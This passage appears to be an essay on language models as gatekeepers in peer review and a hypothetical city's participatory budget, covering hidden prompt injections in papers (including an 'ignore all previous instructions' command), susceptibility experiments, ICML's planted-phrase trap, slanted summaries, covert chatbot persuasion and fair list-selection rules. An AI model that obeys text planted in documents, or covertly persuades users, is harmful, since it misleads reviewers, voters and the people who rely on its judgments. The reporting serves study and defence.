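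One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules. Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the paper. An author who only wants to expose a reviewer can instead ask the model to mention an irrelevant theorem. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), an author who had hidden a prompt admits that they hadn't considered a neutral instruction and would choose one in hindsight, but adds that a reviewer will notice absurd output, such as a risotto recipe, and work around it.

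The practice continued after the publicity. In October 2026 a biomedical engineering journal published an article containing instructions such as "avoid mentioning any negative aspects" (Jones, 2026, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it in November (Times Higher Education, 2026, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*). The authors confirmed that they had hidden a prompt in a revised version of the manuscript, in white, one-point type (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*).

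Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second paper with a hidden instruction, which the researcher Nick Brown found by searching the file for "Ignore". The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The journal's version of the paper doesn't contain it. Authors can remove such text before publication, so searches of published papers will miss some attempts.

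### New rules for authors and reviewers

Conferences have responded with rules for authors and reviewers. ICLR's 2026 policy classes hidden instructions to models as research misconduct. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AISTATS, another machine learning conference, classes instructions that favour the paper as misconduct too and bans reviewers from using language models. ICML offered two policies in 2026. One banned the use of models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, will pilot several AI-assisted tools for its 2027 round while keeping people responsible for the reviews (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*).

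It is much less clear whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found better evidence that policies had spread than that they had changed behaviour. ICML's organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of the two policies. Acceptance rates under the two were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost the same. Neither policy allowed model-written reviews, so this doesn't show that such reviews are harmless. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using a model admitted to using one.

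### What happens when researchers plant the text

The first attempts to measure the effect of hidden instructions gave mixed results. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added an instruction found in real papers to two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each version five times. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses. Both papers scored highly without the instruction, which left little room for an increase.

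A stronger instruction did raise the scores. It presented acceptance as the reviewer's own preference, asked for the highest possible scores, and began with a marker like those that open a user's turn in a chat. GPT-4o's average score across 26 rejected papers rose from 7.93 to 9.79.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, ran a larger test in which ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no injection, with an injected sentence that called the paper really good and asked for high scores, and with one that did the opposite. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of papers that scored 6 ("borderline accept") or higher.

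| Model | No injection | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The human reviewers gave a score of 6 or better in 43% of cases. Keuper's abstract reports acceptance rates above 95% "in many models" even without an injection, but only two of the ten models exceeded 95%. Five others had rates from 54 to 94%, still above the human figure, even though every model's instructions stated that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers.

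The criticism column shows how much the planted sentence controlled the outcome. Mistral Medium already accepted 99% of papers, so praise made almost no difference, but criticism cut its acceptance rate to zero. A test that only tries to raise scores can therefore make a lenient model look robust.

Llama's apparent resistance is also misleading. It gave scores that don't exist on ICLR's scale in 56% of its reviews, and the two other models that barely reacted to the attacks gave such scores in 60% and 70% of theirs. The attacks seem to have had little effect on these three models because they were bad at following instructions in general.

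### Resistance to one well-known sentence

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, several of them from 2026, on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. An altered font showed human readers something harmless, such as a copyright notice, while software extracted a command to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. The study then looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8.

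The command raised 71% of these papers to a score of 8 or higher with Gemini 3 Flash and 67% with GPT-4o mini, but only 1.8% with GPT-5.4. The share was also low with Claude Haiku 4.5, at most 7.6% at any of the three conferences. Newer models weren't always safer, since the command worked in 63 to 71% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026.

GPT-5.4's figure partly reflects its harsh scoring, because a paper that starts with a low score has further to rise. A fairer measure is the share of papers whose score rose at all, which was 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. Harsh scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two models.

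GPT-5 mini's results differed greatly between the two experiments. In Keuper's, its acceptance rate rose from 54 to 100%, while in Li and colleagues', only 7 to 8% of its low-scoring papers reached an 8. Li and colleagues' higher threshold explains some of the difference, but the wording of the instructions probably explains more. Keuper's sentence sounded like a comment from the person requesting the review and came just before the paper. Li and colleagues used the most familiar phrase in prompt injection, which developers have good reason to train their models to ignore. They acknowledge that they tested only one instruction in this comparison, so the GPT-5 family's good result may not extend to attacks with different wording.

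### Wording, position and the parts of a review that change

Further tests on Gemini 3 Flash support this explanation. Li and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction mattered most. Its position also mattered, and the end of the paper worked best. Repeating the instruction brought no consistent gain. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes how authors can also refine the wording on a substitute model before they submit.

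Whether hidden text reaches the model can depend on how the software reads the file. Keuper found that ChatGPT and common text extractors passed on white and tiny text, while tools that read an image of the page missed it. Reading an image should also defeat the altered font, because the image contains only what a person would see. Harbrook could process attached files this way, though visible instructions would still reach the model.

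In Keuper's experiment, the planted text hardly affected the model's summary of the paper but did affect the lists of strengths and weaknesses, so an area chair who checks only that the summary fits the paper would see nothing wrong. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* tested whether hidden text stops models from noticing errors, using versions of one urology paper with a deliberate flaw in the methods, results or discussion. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that the three older models in this test found fewer of the flaws when the paper contained hidden text. Telling the models to be strict didn't reliably help.

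An author can also raise the score without giving the model any instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than 50% of the time when the model had first recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and one dollar per paper. The rewording also raised scores for soundness.

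Among the models Gal tested, GPT-5.4 mini raised its average rating by 0.88 points out of 10. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the hidden command had not raised any low-scoring paper to an 8 with this model. Resistance to commands therefore gives little protection against flattering prose, which contains no hidden command for a filter to remove. A rule against such prose would also be hard to write, because honest authors rewrite their abstracts to make them clearer.

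Scores that don't drop when a paper gets worse are just as worrying. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 391 edits to accepted papers each broke a step that the paper's conclusions depended on. These edits didn't change the automated reviewers' scores significantly more than harmless edits did. For Harbrook, the equivalent would be a model that gives the ramp proposal the same score after someone moves the ramp to a street with no steps.

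### When nearly everything passes

A model that accepts almost every submission does little to screen them. If ICML relied on a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Keuper's test, about 23,200 papers would pass. The committee would still have to reject more than 16,600 of them on other grounds, so whoever or whatever supplied those grounds would do most of the screening.

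In Harbrook, a 94% pass rate would leave 244 of the 260 proposals competing for 60 places with the engineers. If a clerk filled the places in order of arrival, they would be full after roughly the first 64 submissions. A ramp proposal that arrived 200th would have no chance, however good it was. The records would show that it had passed the model's assessment, so residents who blamed its exclusion on bias in the model would be mistaken.

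Leniency also changes how much a submitter can gain from an attack. If the model only passes or fails proposals, a hidden instruction helps little, because the proposal would probably pass anyway. If the clerk sorts by score, a small increase can determine whether a proposal gets a place. Suppose there are 60 places, ten proposals score 9, and 200 score 8. The ten all get places, and a random draw for the remaining 50 gives each of the 200 a one in four chance. A hidden instruction that raises one of them to 9 guarantees it a place.

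A model that scores every proposal between 8 and 9 can still be useful if it ranks them well, because a clerk can take the top 60. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that lenient models don't separate good submissions from bad ones as clearly as a committee needs. Their ICLR 2025 sample had four groups of about equal size, one of rejected papers and three of papers accepted at different levels. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 2.7% of the sample below 8. Even if all of those were rejected papers, nearly nine in ten rejected papers must have scored 8 or more.

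A severe model creates the same problem by scoring too many papers below the cut-off. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of that sample below 8, although the conference had accepted about three-quarters of it. At a threshold of 8, almost nothing would pass, and someone would have to choose among the papers that failed. Before using the ranking, Harbrook can check for both problems by counting how many proposals share each score near the cut-off.

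Some of the reported leniency may come from the choice of papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that rejected papers scored above borderline acceptance before anyone had tampered with them. It suggests this is because authors often improve rejected papers and publicly post only those they consider strong. The 26 papers in *Publish to Perish* could have the same bias. Keuper avoided this bias by sampling initial submissions and comparing the models' reviews with the first human reviews of the same papers.

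Evidence from real decisions also suggests leniency. Wang and colleagues cite a study of ICLR 2024 that matched similar papers and found that those with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if they were borderline. The study had to infer which reviews were AI-assisted, so it can't prove that the model caused the difference, but one generous review would be expected to matter most when the other reviewers were undecided.

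Models may still write very good criticism. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. A model can therefore help an author improve a paper or an engineer find faults in a plan. But good criticism doesn't make the model's score safe to use as a cut-off, especially when the author knows that a model will produce it.

### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

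Conference organisers have used hidden text themselves. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how ICML caught reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident.

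The trap flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people, and a person checked each flagged review. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

They also admit that the trap mainly catches careless reviewers who upload the file and copy the answer. A reviewer can avoid it by removing the hidden text, rewording the review or using a model that ignores the instruction. The survey figure of 22.5% suggests that many more reviewers broke the ban, although some may have used a model only to tidy their prose.

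ICML's trap is also the best field evidence that hidden text works. Hidden text in submissions altered at least 795 real reviews, and the reviewers sent them in without noticing. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that authors' instructions had changed official decisions. An author's instruction might succeed less often than ICML's because a false verdict is harder to get from a model than two harmless phrases, but it would reach the model the same way, through the submitted file.

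NeurIPS tried a similar method in 2026 and met more resistance. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found hidden instructions after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had planted them and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake and penalised honest authors without ever realising it. When reviewers asked about the text, the organisers told them not to hold it against the paper, but this didn't help authors whose reviewers never asked.

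Auer argues that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replies that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. The two conferences' methods may also differ in accuracy. One NeurIPS reviewer saw the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing, and the phrases it requested included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. NeurIPS hasn't explained how it distinguishes a person's use of such a phrase from a chatbot's, saying that details would make the trap less effective.

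Secrecy may be less necessary than NeurIPS assumes. ICML's trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people. If Harbrook wanted to check whether clerks who had promised to read proposals themselves were pasting them into a chatbot, it could announce that some files contained planted text. Clerks who used a chatbot could then evade the trap if they were careful, but no resident would have a proposal rejected because of text the city had planted.

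## How far the human vote corrects the gatekeeper

The reviewers whom ICML caught had the final say over what they submitted, but they still sent in 795 reviews containing planted phrases. This weakens a defence of model gatekeepers that organisers often give, which is that residents or officials make the final decision and will correct mistakes in the model's sorting and summarising.

Voters can correct the gatekeeper only if they notice that something is wrong, know which alternative is missing, and have a way to bring it back. The table applies these conditions to three failures in Harbrook.

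| Failure | Can voters notice it? | Do they know the alternative? | Can they bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summary: the river-path project's 60 words leave out the ramp | Only by comparing the summary with the full file | Yes, once they open the file | Partly: they can vote for the project, but other voters still see the bad summary |
| Bad ranking: the ballot lists the river-path project last because of an unfair score | They see the order but not the reason for it | Yes, the ballot lists all 24 projects | Yes, by voting for it |
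| Missing proposal: the eligibility check wrongly rejects the ramp | No, the ballot shows no gap | Only the proposer and people who have heard about it | No, the ballot has no space for new proposals |

Voters can correct a bad ranking most easily when it appears on the ballot, although the order still affects some votes. A bad ranking at an earlier stage keeps a proposal off the shortlist, so voters can't choose it. Voters who look ahead can sometimes defeat a hostile agenda, but they can't take into account an option they have never heard of.

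Many voters also have to notice the error. An official who spots a bad summary can fix it for everyone, but a voter can change only their own vote. Suppose 1,200 residents would support the river-path project if they knew it included a ramp, but only 10% of them open the full file. The project then gains 120 votes from the ramp instead of 1,200.

### Noticing what is missing

An omission is hard to notice because it leaves no words in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). People also tend to assume that what they have read is enough. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and recommend whether to merge it with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral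 fact and only one side's arguments.

People who read only one side rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide as highly as the control group did, and they were slightly more confident in their recommendation. But about 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

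When the researchers showed some of these people the other side, about a third changed their recommendation. Readers can therefore partly correct for a one-sided summary if someone supplies the rest or gives them a reason to look for it. Participants who were asked said they would be fairly curious to read a second article, so a prominent link to the full file might help.

Even professionals often fail to notice when something has been left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects detection rates from medicine, where doctors increasingly receive machine-written notes. In one study, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4%, which the paper calls an optimistic upper bound. Most voters have less training and less time, and won't have the source open.

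Software can help by flagging likely omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that learns from older, human-written medical summaries what kinds of sentences clinicians usually include, then flags any that are missing from a new summary. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. But a detector that learns what summaries usually include could easily miss an unusual request, such as the ramp.

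A direct reminder may work better for voters. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, people tend to judge by the information they are given, but telling them that something may be missing reduces this error. Harbrook could print "This project combines eight requests, and this summary mentions two" under the river-path summary. Someone has to count the requests first, and the reminder doesn't help a proposal that never reached the ballot.

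### Summaries and recommendations that change choices

A slanted summary can influence readers even when other sources are on the same page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward its slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

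Support for policies changed less consistently. Summaries that stressed harms reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations, while those that stressed benefits had no detectable effect. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason for Harbrook to check for summaries that dwell on a project's drawbacks. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew little about the issue, and many residents would know little about a project at the other end of the city.

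People can also absorb bias from recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people read the résumés of five job applicants with closely matched qualifications and pick three to interview. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When a simulated AI system favoured one racial group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some people followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

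The applicants were so similar that participants lost little by following the recommendation. They also had only four minutes for each decision. The result is most relevant to close decisions, such as an engineer choosing between the proposals ranked 59th and 62nd. It doesn't show that people would follow a model's recommendation to reject a proposal they could see was much better.

Labelling a summary as machine-written may not reduce its influence. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies moved participants' views by almost 10 points, and the label made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

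### When people override the model

Some people defer to a model less than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US military cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but they call their findings limited.

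It may also matter whether people form their own answer before they see the model's output. Kahn and colleagues' participants already had an answer when the advice arrived, so they could compare the two. Participants in the résumé experiment had no prior answer, and neither does a resident who reads a summary first. For its eligibility check, Harbrook could have a clerk judge a sample of proposals before seeing the model's verdicts.

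Officials don't behave consistently either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which police officers followed incorrect advice even though nothing obliged them to. American judges often departed from algorithmic advice, but typically made matters worse. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. A high override rate therefore doesn't show good oversight unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right.

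*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a tool, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. A reliable tool can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more over-reliance errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If Harbrook's model is right about 95 rejections in a row, the clerk may not read the 96th carefully.

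The best evidence that people can correct a biased shortlist comes from Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. Its software gives recruiters a list of 100 candidates for each job, but they can also search the whole database. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each group of candidates, they divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

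| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after the same recruiters searched further | 0.88 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters reduced the gap when they chose from the list and reduced it further when they searched beyond it. The database hid names, photos and gender, so they weren't simply picking women. But recruiters decided when to use the list, so the jobs where they used it may differ from the jobs where they didn't, and the measure doesn't account for qualifications. The result still suggests that access to candidates outside the list matters. Harbrook's engineers would have similar access if they could browse all 260 proposals, but voters with a closed ballot would not.

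### The charity experiments

People can also vote freely after a model has influenced their discussion of the options. Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). They put 879 people into groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then privately split it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the real donations.

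The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared discussions without a facilitator to discussions facilitated by one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised what people had said. The other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement. Both had instructions not to suggest how to split the money.

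Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the other version. Agreement had little room to rise further, because at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser and 5.5 points lower with the other facilitator. If residents divided Harbrook's €2 million this way, a 5.5-point shift would move €110,000, more than the €60,000 needed for the ramp. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would appear by chance. But in any one comparison, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 0.1%.

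The chat transcripts suggest how this happened. In one group from the first experiment, a participant proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another preferred 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both splits, then asked whether the group would accept the second. The group's final split gave nothing to the orphans. A facilitator who restates an extreme proposal can make it the starting point for everyone else.

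Participants still preferred facilitated discussions. Many said the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, yet their ratings of how well they had been heard were no higher (4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without), and participation was no more equal. High approval is therefore weak evidence that a summariser is neutral. Each participant was free to ignore what the model had repeated when making the final private split, but the facilitators still influenced the result. The experiments had no human facilitators, so they can't show whether a person summarising the discussion would have had the same effect.

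### How a small shift can grow

A summary may have a larger effect when people keep reading machine-written versions of one another's views. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and it changes at every step according to this equation:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ(t))

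Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and xᵢ(0) is the opinion they started with. λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they give to that starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of their attention that goes to person j, and the shares add up to 1. The function f turns the opinion person j holds into the one others perceive after a model has edited or explained j's words. If the model changes nothing, f(x) = x, and the equation becomes a standard model of how opinions spread.

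Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the car park only through a model that rewrites their messages. Ana starts at 0.3, mildly against, and Ben at 0.5, undecided. Each has a stubbornness of 0.2 and gives the remaining weight of 0.8 to the other's opinion as the model presents it. The model moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards full support, so f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1. Ben's 0.5 reaches Ana as 0.55, and Ana's 0.3 reaches Ben as 0.37. After one step, Ana's opinion is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.50.

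| Step | Ana | Ben | Average | Average if the model changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Long run | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Applying the model once to the two people's starting opinions raises them by an average of 0.06. In the long run, their average opinion rises by 0.17, almost three times as much, and both end up in favour. The long-run rise is larger because each rewritten message shifts the reader's opinion slightly, the reader's next message starts from that shifted opinion, and the model shifts it again.

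The shift grows only if people are open enough to one another. If Ana and Ben each had a stubbornness of 0.5, the average would end at about 0.45, a rise of less than 0.06. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on real social networks, with transformations estimated from a model's edits of real posts, and found long-run shifts up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The slant also has to be consistent. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, most of the older models turned neutral interviews negative in 7.3 to 8.6% of their summaries, but turned negative ones neutral at least as often, so the changes would partly cancel out. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found consistent slants when they asked models to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning. One model, Gemma 3 12B, pushed posts towards support on every topic in the main test except atheism.

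The model predicts no growth for Harbrook's ballot, because residents read the summary once and then vote. The risk is greater in a process with several rounds, such as a consultation that shows residents a summary, collects new comments and summarises those. A slant too small to matter in any one summary could build up over the rounds until it matters.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The equation assumes that people always move a fixed share of the way towards what they read. A large field experiment suggests that they may move much less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever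 the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been a ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed about 1% of votes in the intended direction and the open conversation about 21%. The 1% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 21% estimate reflects opinions immediately after the conversation, so some of that effect might have faded.

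One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Rarity explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people whose exposure resulted from the assignment. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

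A slanted ballot summary falls between the two. It needs no opening, because voters read it just before they choose and it is about the choice itself. But at 60 words it is about as long as the covert argument, and it can't answer a reader's objections. The shift Xu and colleagues measured, a quarter of a standard deviation, is probably a better guide than either figure, though their participants also answered questions straight after reading. Even a change of one percentage point would be 50 votes among 5,000 residents, enough to decide which project gets the last of the money.

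The experiment found no clear sign that the covert effect grew from week to week. That counts against the idea that repetition alone makes a slant powerful, but it doesn't test the mechanism in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, because the chatbot argued with each person separately and didn't rewrite the messages people sent each other. It also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a slanted summary pushes everyone the same way.

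People whom the chatbot covertly tried to persuade rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this gives companies a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion. Harbrook would not face the same pressure, because a city's residents can't switch to a different ballot.

Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outside observers can look for it. Anyone can likewise compare Harbrook's published summaries with the project files and show that one is slanted. But they would also need the list of rejected proposals to find out that the ramp is missing from the ballot.

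## Selection rules that guarantee representation

Voters can't correct the omission of a proposal they never knew about, so the fairness of a list depends on how it is built. One way to build it is to ask a model which statements or proposals matter most. Another is to use a fixed rule that counts who supports what and has been proven to produce only lists that meet a stated standard of fairness. A model may still help, but the rule decides what goes on the list.

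### A guarantee for groups that agree

The most common standard, justified representation, comes from research on electing committees. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) define it in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* for voters who each approve any number of candidates for a committee of fixed size. In a consultation, the candidates are statements and the committee is the list that voters or officials read. With n people and k places on the list, a group is large enough to deserve a place if it has at least n/k members. The list satisfies justified representation if, in every such group whose members all support the same statement, at least one member supports a statement on the list.

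Suppose 1,000 Harbrook residents take part and the list has five places, so n/k is 200. If 200 residents all support a statement about the Mill Lane ramp, an acceptable list must include a statement that at least one of them supports. This holds even if only one of them thought of the ramp and the others agreed when asked, whereas the shortlisting rule that spreads places among proposers would count only that one resident.

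Greedy approval voting always meets the standard. It picks the statement with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats with the people who remain. Suppose that after five picks, 200 supporters of the ramp had supported none of the statements picked. The ramp would then have had at least 200 remaining supporters at every pick, so each statement picked must have had at least 200 too. The five picks would have set aside at least 1,000 people, which is everyone, so no such group of 200 could be left.

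Taking the five most popular statements doesn't meet the standard. Suppose 600 residents support every statement asking for lamps, 250 support every statement asking for the ramp, 150 want benches, and nobody supports anything else. If at least five statements ask for lamps, all five chosen will be about lamps, and the 250 residents who want the ramp will get none. The balanced version in the table is stricter.

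| List | Justified representation | Balanced version | Residents with nothing they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on lamps | no | no | 400 |
| One on lamps, four on the ramp | yes | no | 150 |
| Four on lamps, one on the ramp | yes | yes | 150 |
| Three on lamps, one on the ramp, one on benches | yes | yes | 0 |

Justified representation allows a quarter of the residents to take four of the five places, because one statement about lamps satisfies all 600 people who want them. It also allows four nearly identical statements about lamps while the 150 who want benches get nothing, since 150 is fewer than the 200 the rule requires. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) cites a study of real opinions in which one or two were typically enough to satisfy the standard on a list of eight, so any opinions could fill the other places.

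The guarantee to each group is also weak, since one satisfied member out of 200 is enough. *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (2024) proves that greedy approval voting does better, satisfying at least n/k² members of every such group, which is 40 of the 200.

Extended justified representation guarantees more representation to larger groups. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) sets out the general form, under which any group of 400 residents who agree on two statements must include someone who supports at least two statements on the list. The balanced version assigns each statement an equal share of the participants, here 200. It forbids any list that leaves 200 people assigned to statements they don't support when they all support the same other statement. One statement about lamps can then represent only 200 of the 600 residents who want them,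 which rules out the list with four places for the ramp.

The number of places matters as much as the choice of standard. Harbrook's engineers can assess 60 proposals, and with 60 places, a group of 17 residents out of 1,000 is large enough to have a claim. Twenty residents who want the ramp would qualify with 60 places but not with five. Even with 60, their claim is to something they support, not necessarily the ramp, so a proposal for lamps that one of them also likes would meet it.

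### How generative social choice builds a list

These rules need a fixed set of candidates and everyone's vote on each one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to supply both. It introduced the balanced version for this setting, to give each person one statement that captures their view precisely. Extended justified representation adds up a person's ratings across the whole list, which can favour vague statements. Suppose Ana and Ben would each give 3 points to a precise statement of their own view, 2 points to either of two vague statements about a better river path, and nothing to the precise statement of the other's view. The two vague statements give each of them 4 points in total and the two precise ones give each of them 3, so the vague pair wins. The balanced version selects the precise pair.

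The model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, based on what that person wrote. It also finds the statement, out of all that anyone could write, that would get the best rating from a group of a certain size. With 100 participants and five places, the procedure works as follows.

1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. The software adds it to the list, predicts everyone's rating of it, and sets aside the 20 people who would rate it highest.
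3. The procedure repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

If the model answers every question correctly, the list satisfies the balanced version against every possible statement, including those nobody has written. Suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement "excellent", but each ended up with something worse. When the software set aside the first of them, all 20 were still there, so the model would have found a statement that 20 of the remaining people would rate at least that highly. The person set aside must therefore have rated their own statement "excellent" too, which contradicts the assumption.

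The proof requires the model to read many people's opinions together, which limits its use in practice. Fish and colleagues show that if the model could read only 160 of Harbrook's 1,000 residents at a time, no procedure could guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries it made. That is a worst case, in which there are so many narrow statements that the popular ones can't be reliably found. If opinions have more structure, as real ones probably do, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

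### Two pilots

In November 2023 Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. GPT-4 and the procedure turned the answers into five statements, and a new sample of 100 people rated them. The researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement so that the total rating was as high as possible. Seventy-five said their statement captured their view "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and nobody preferred another statement.

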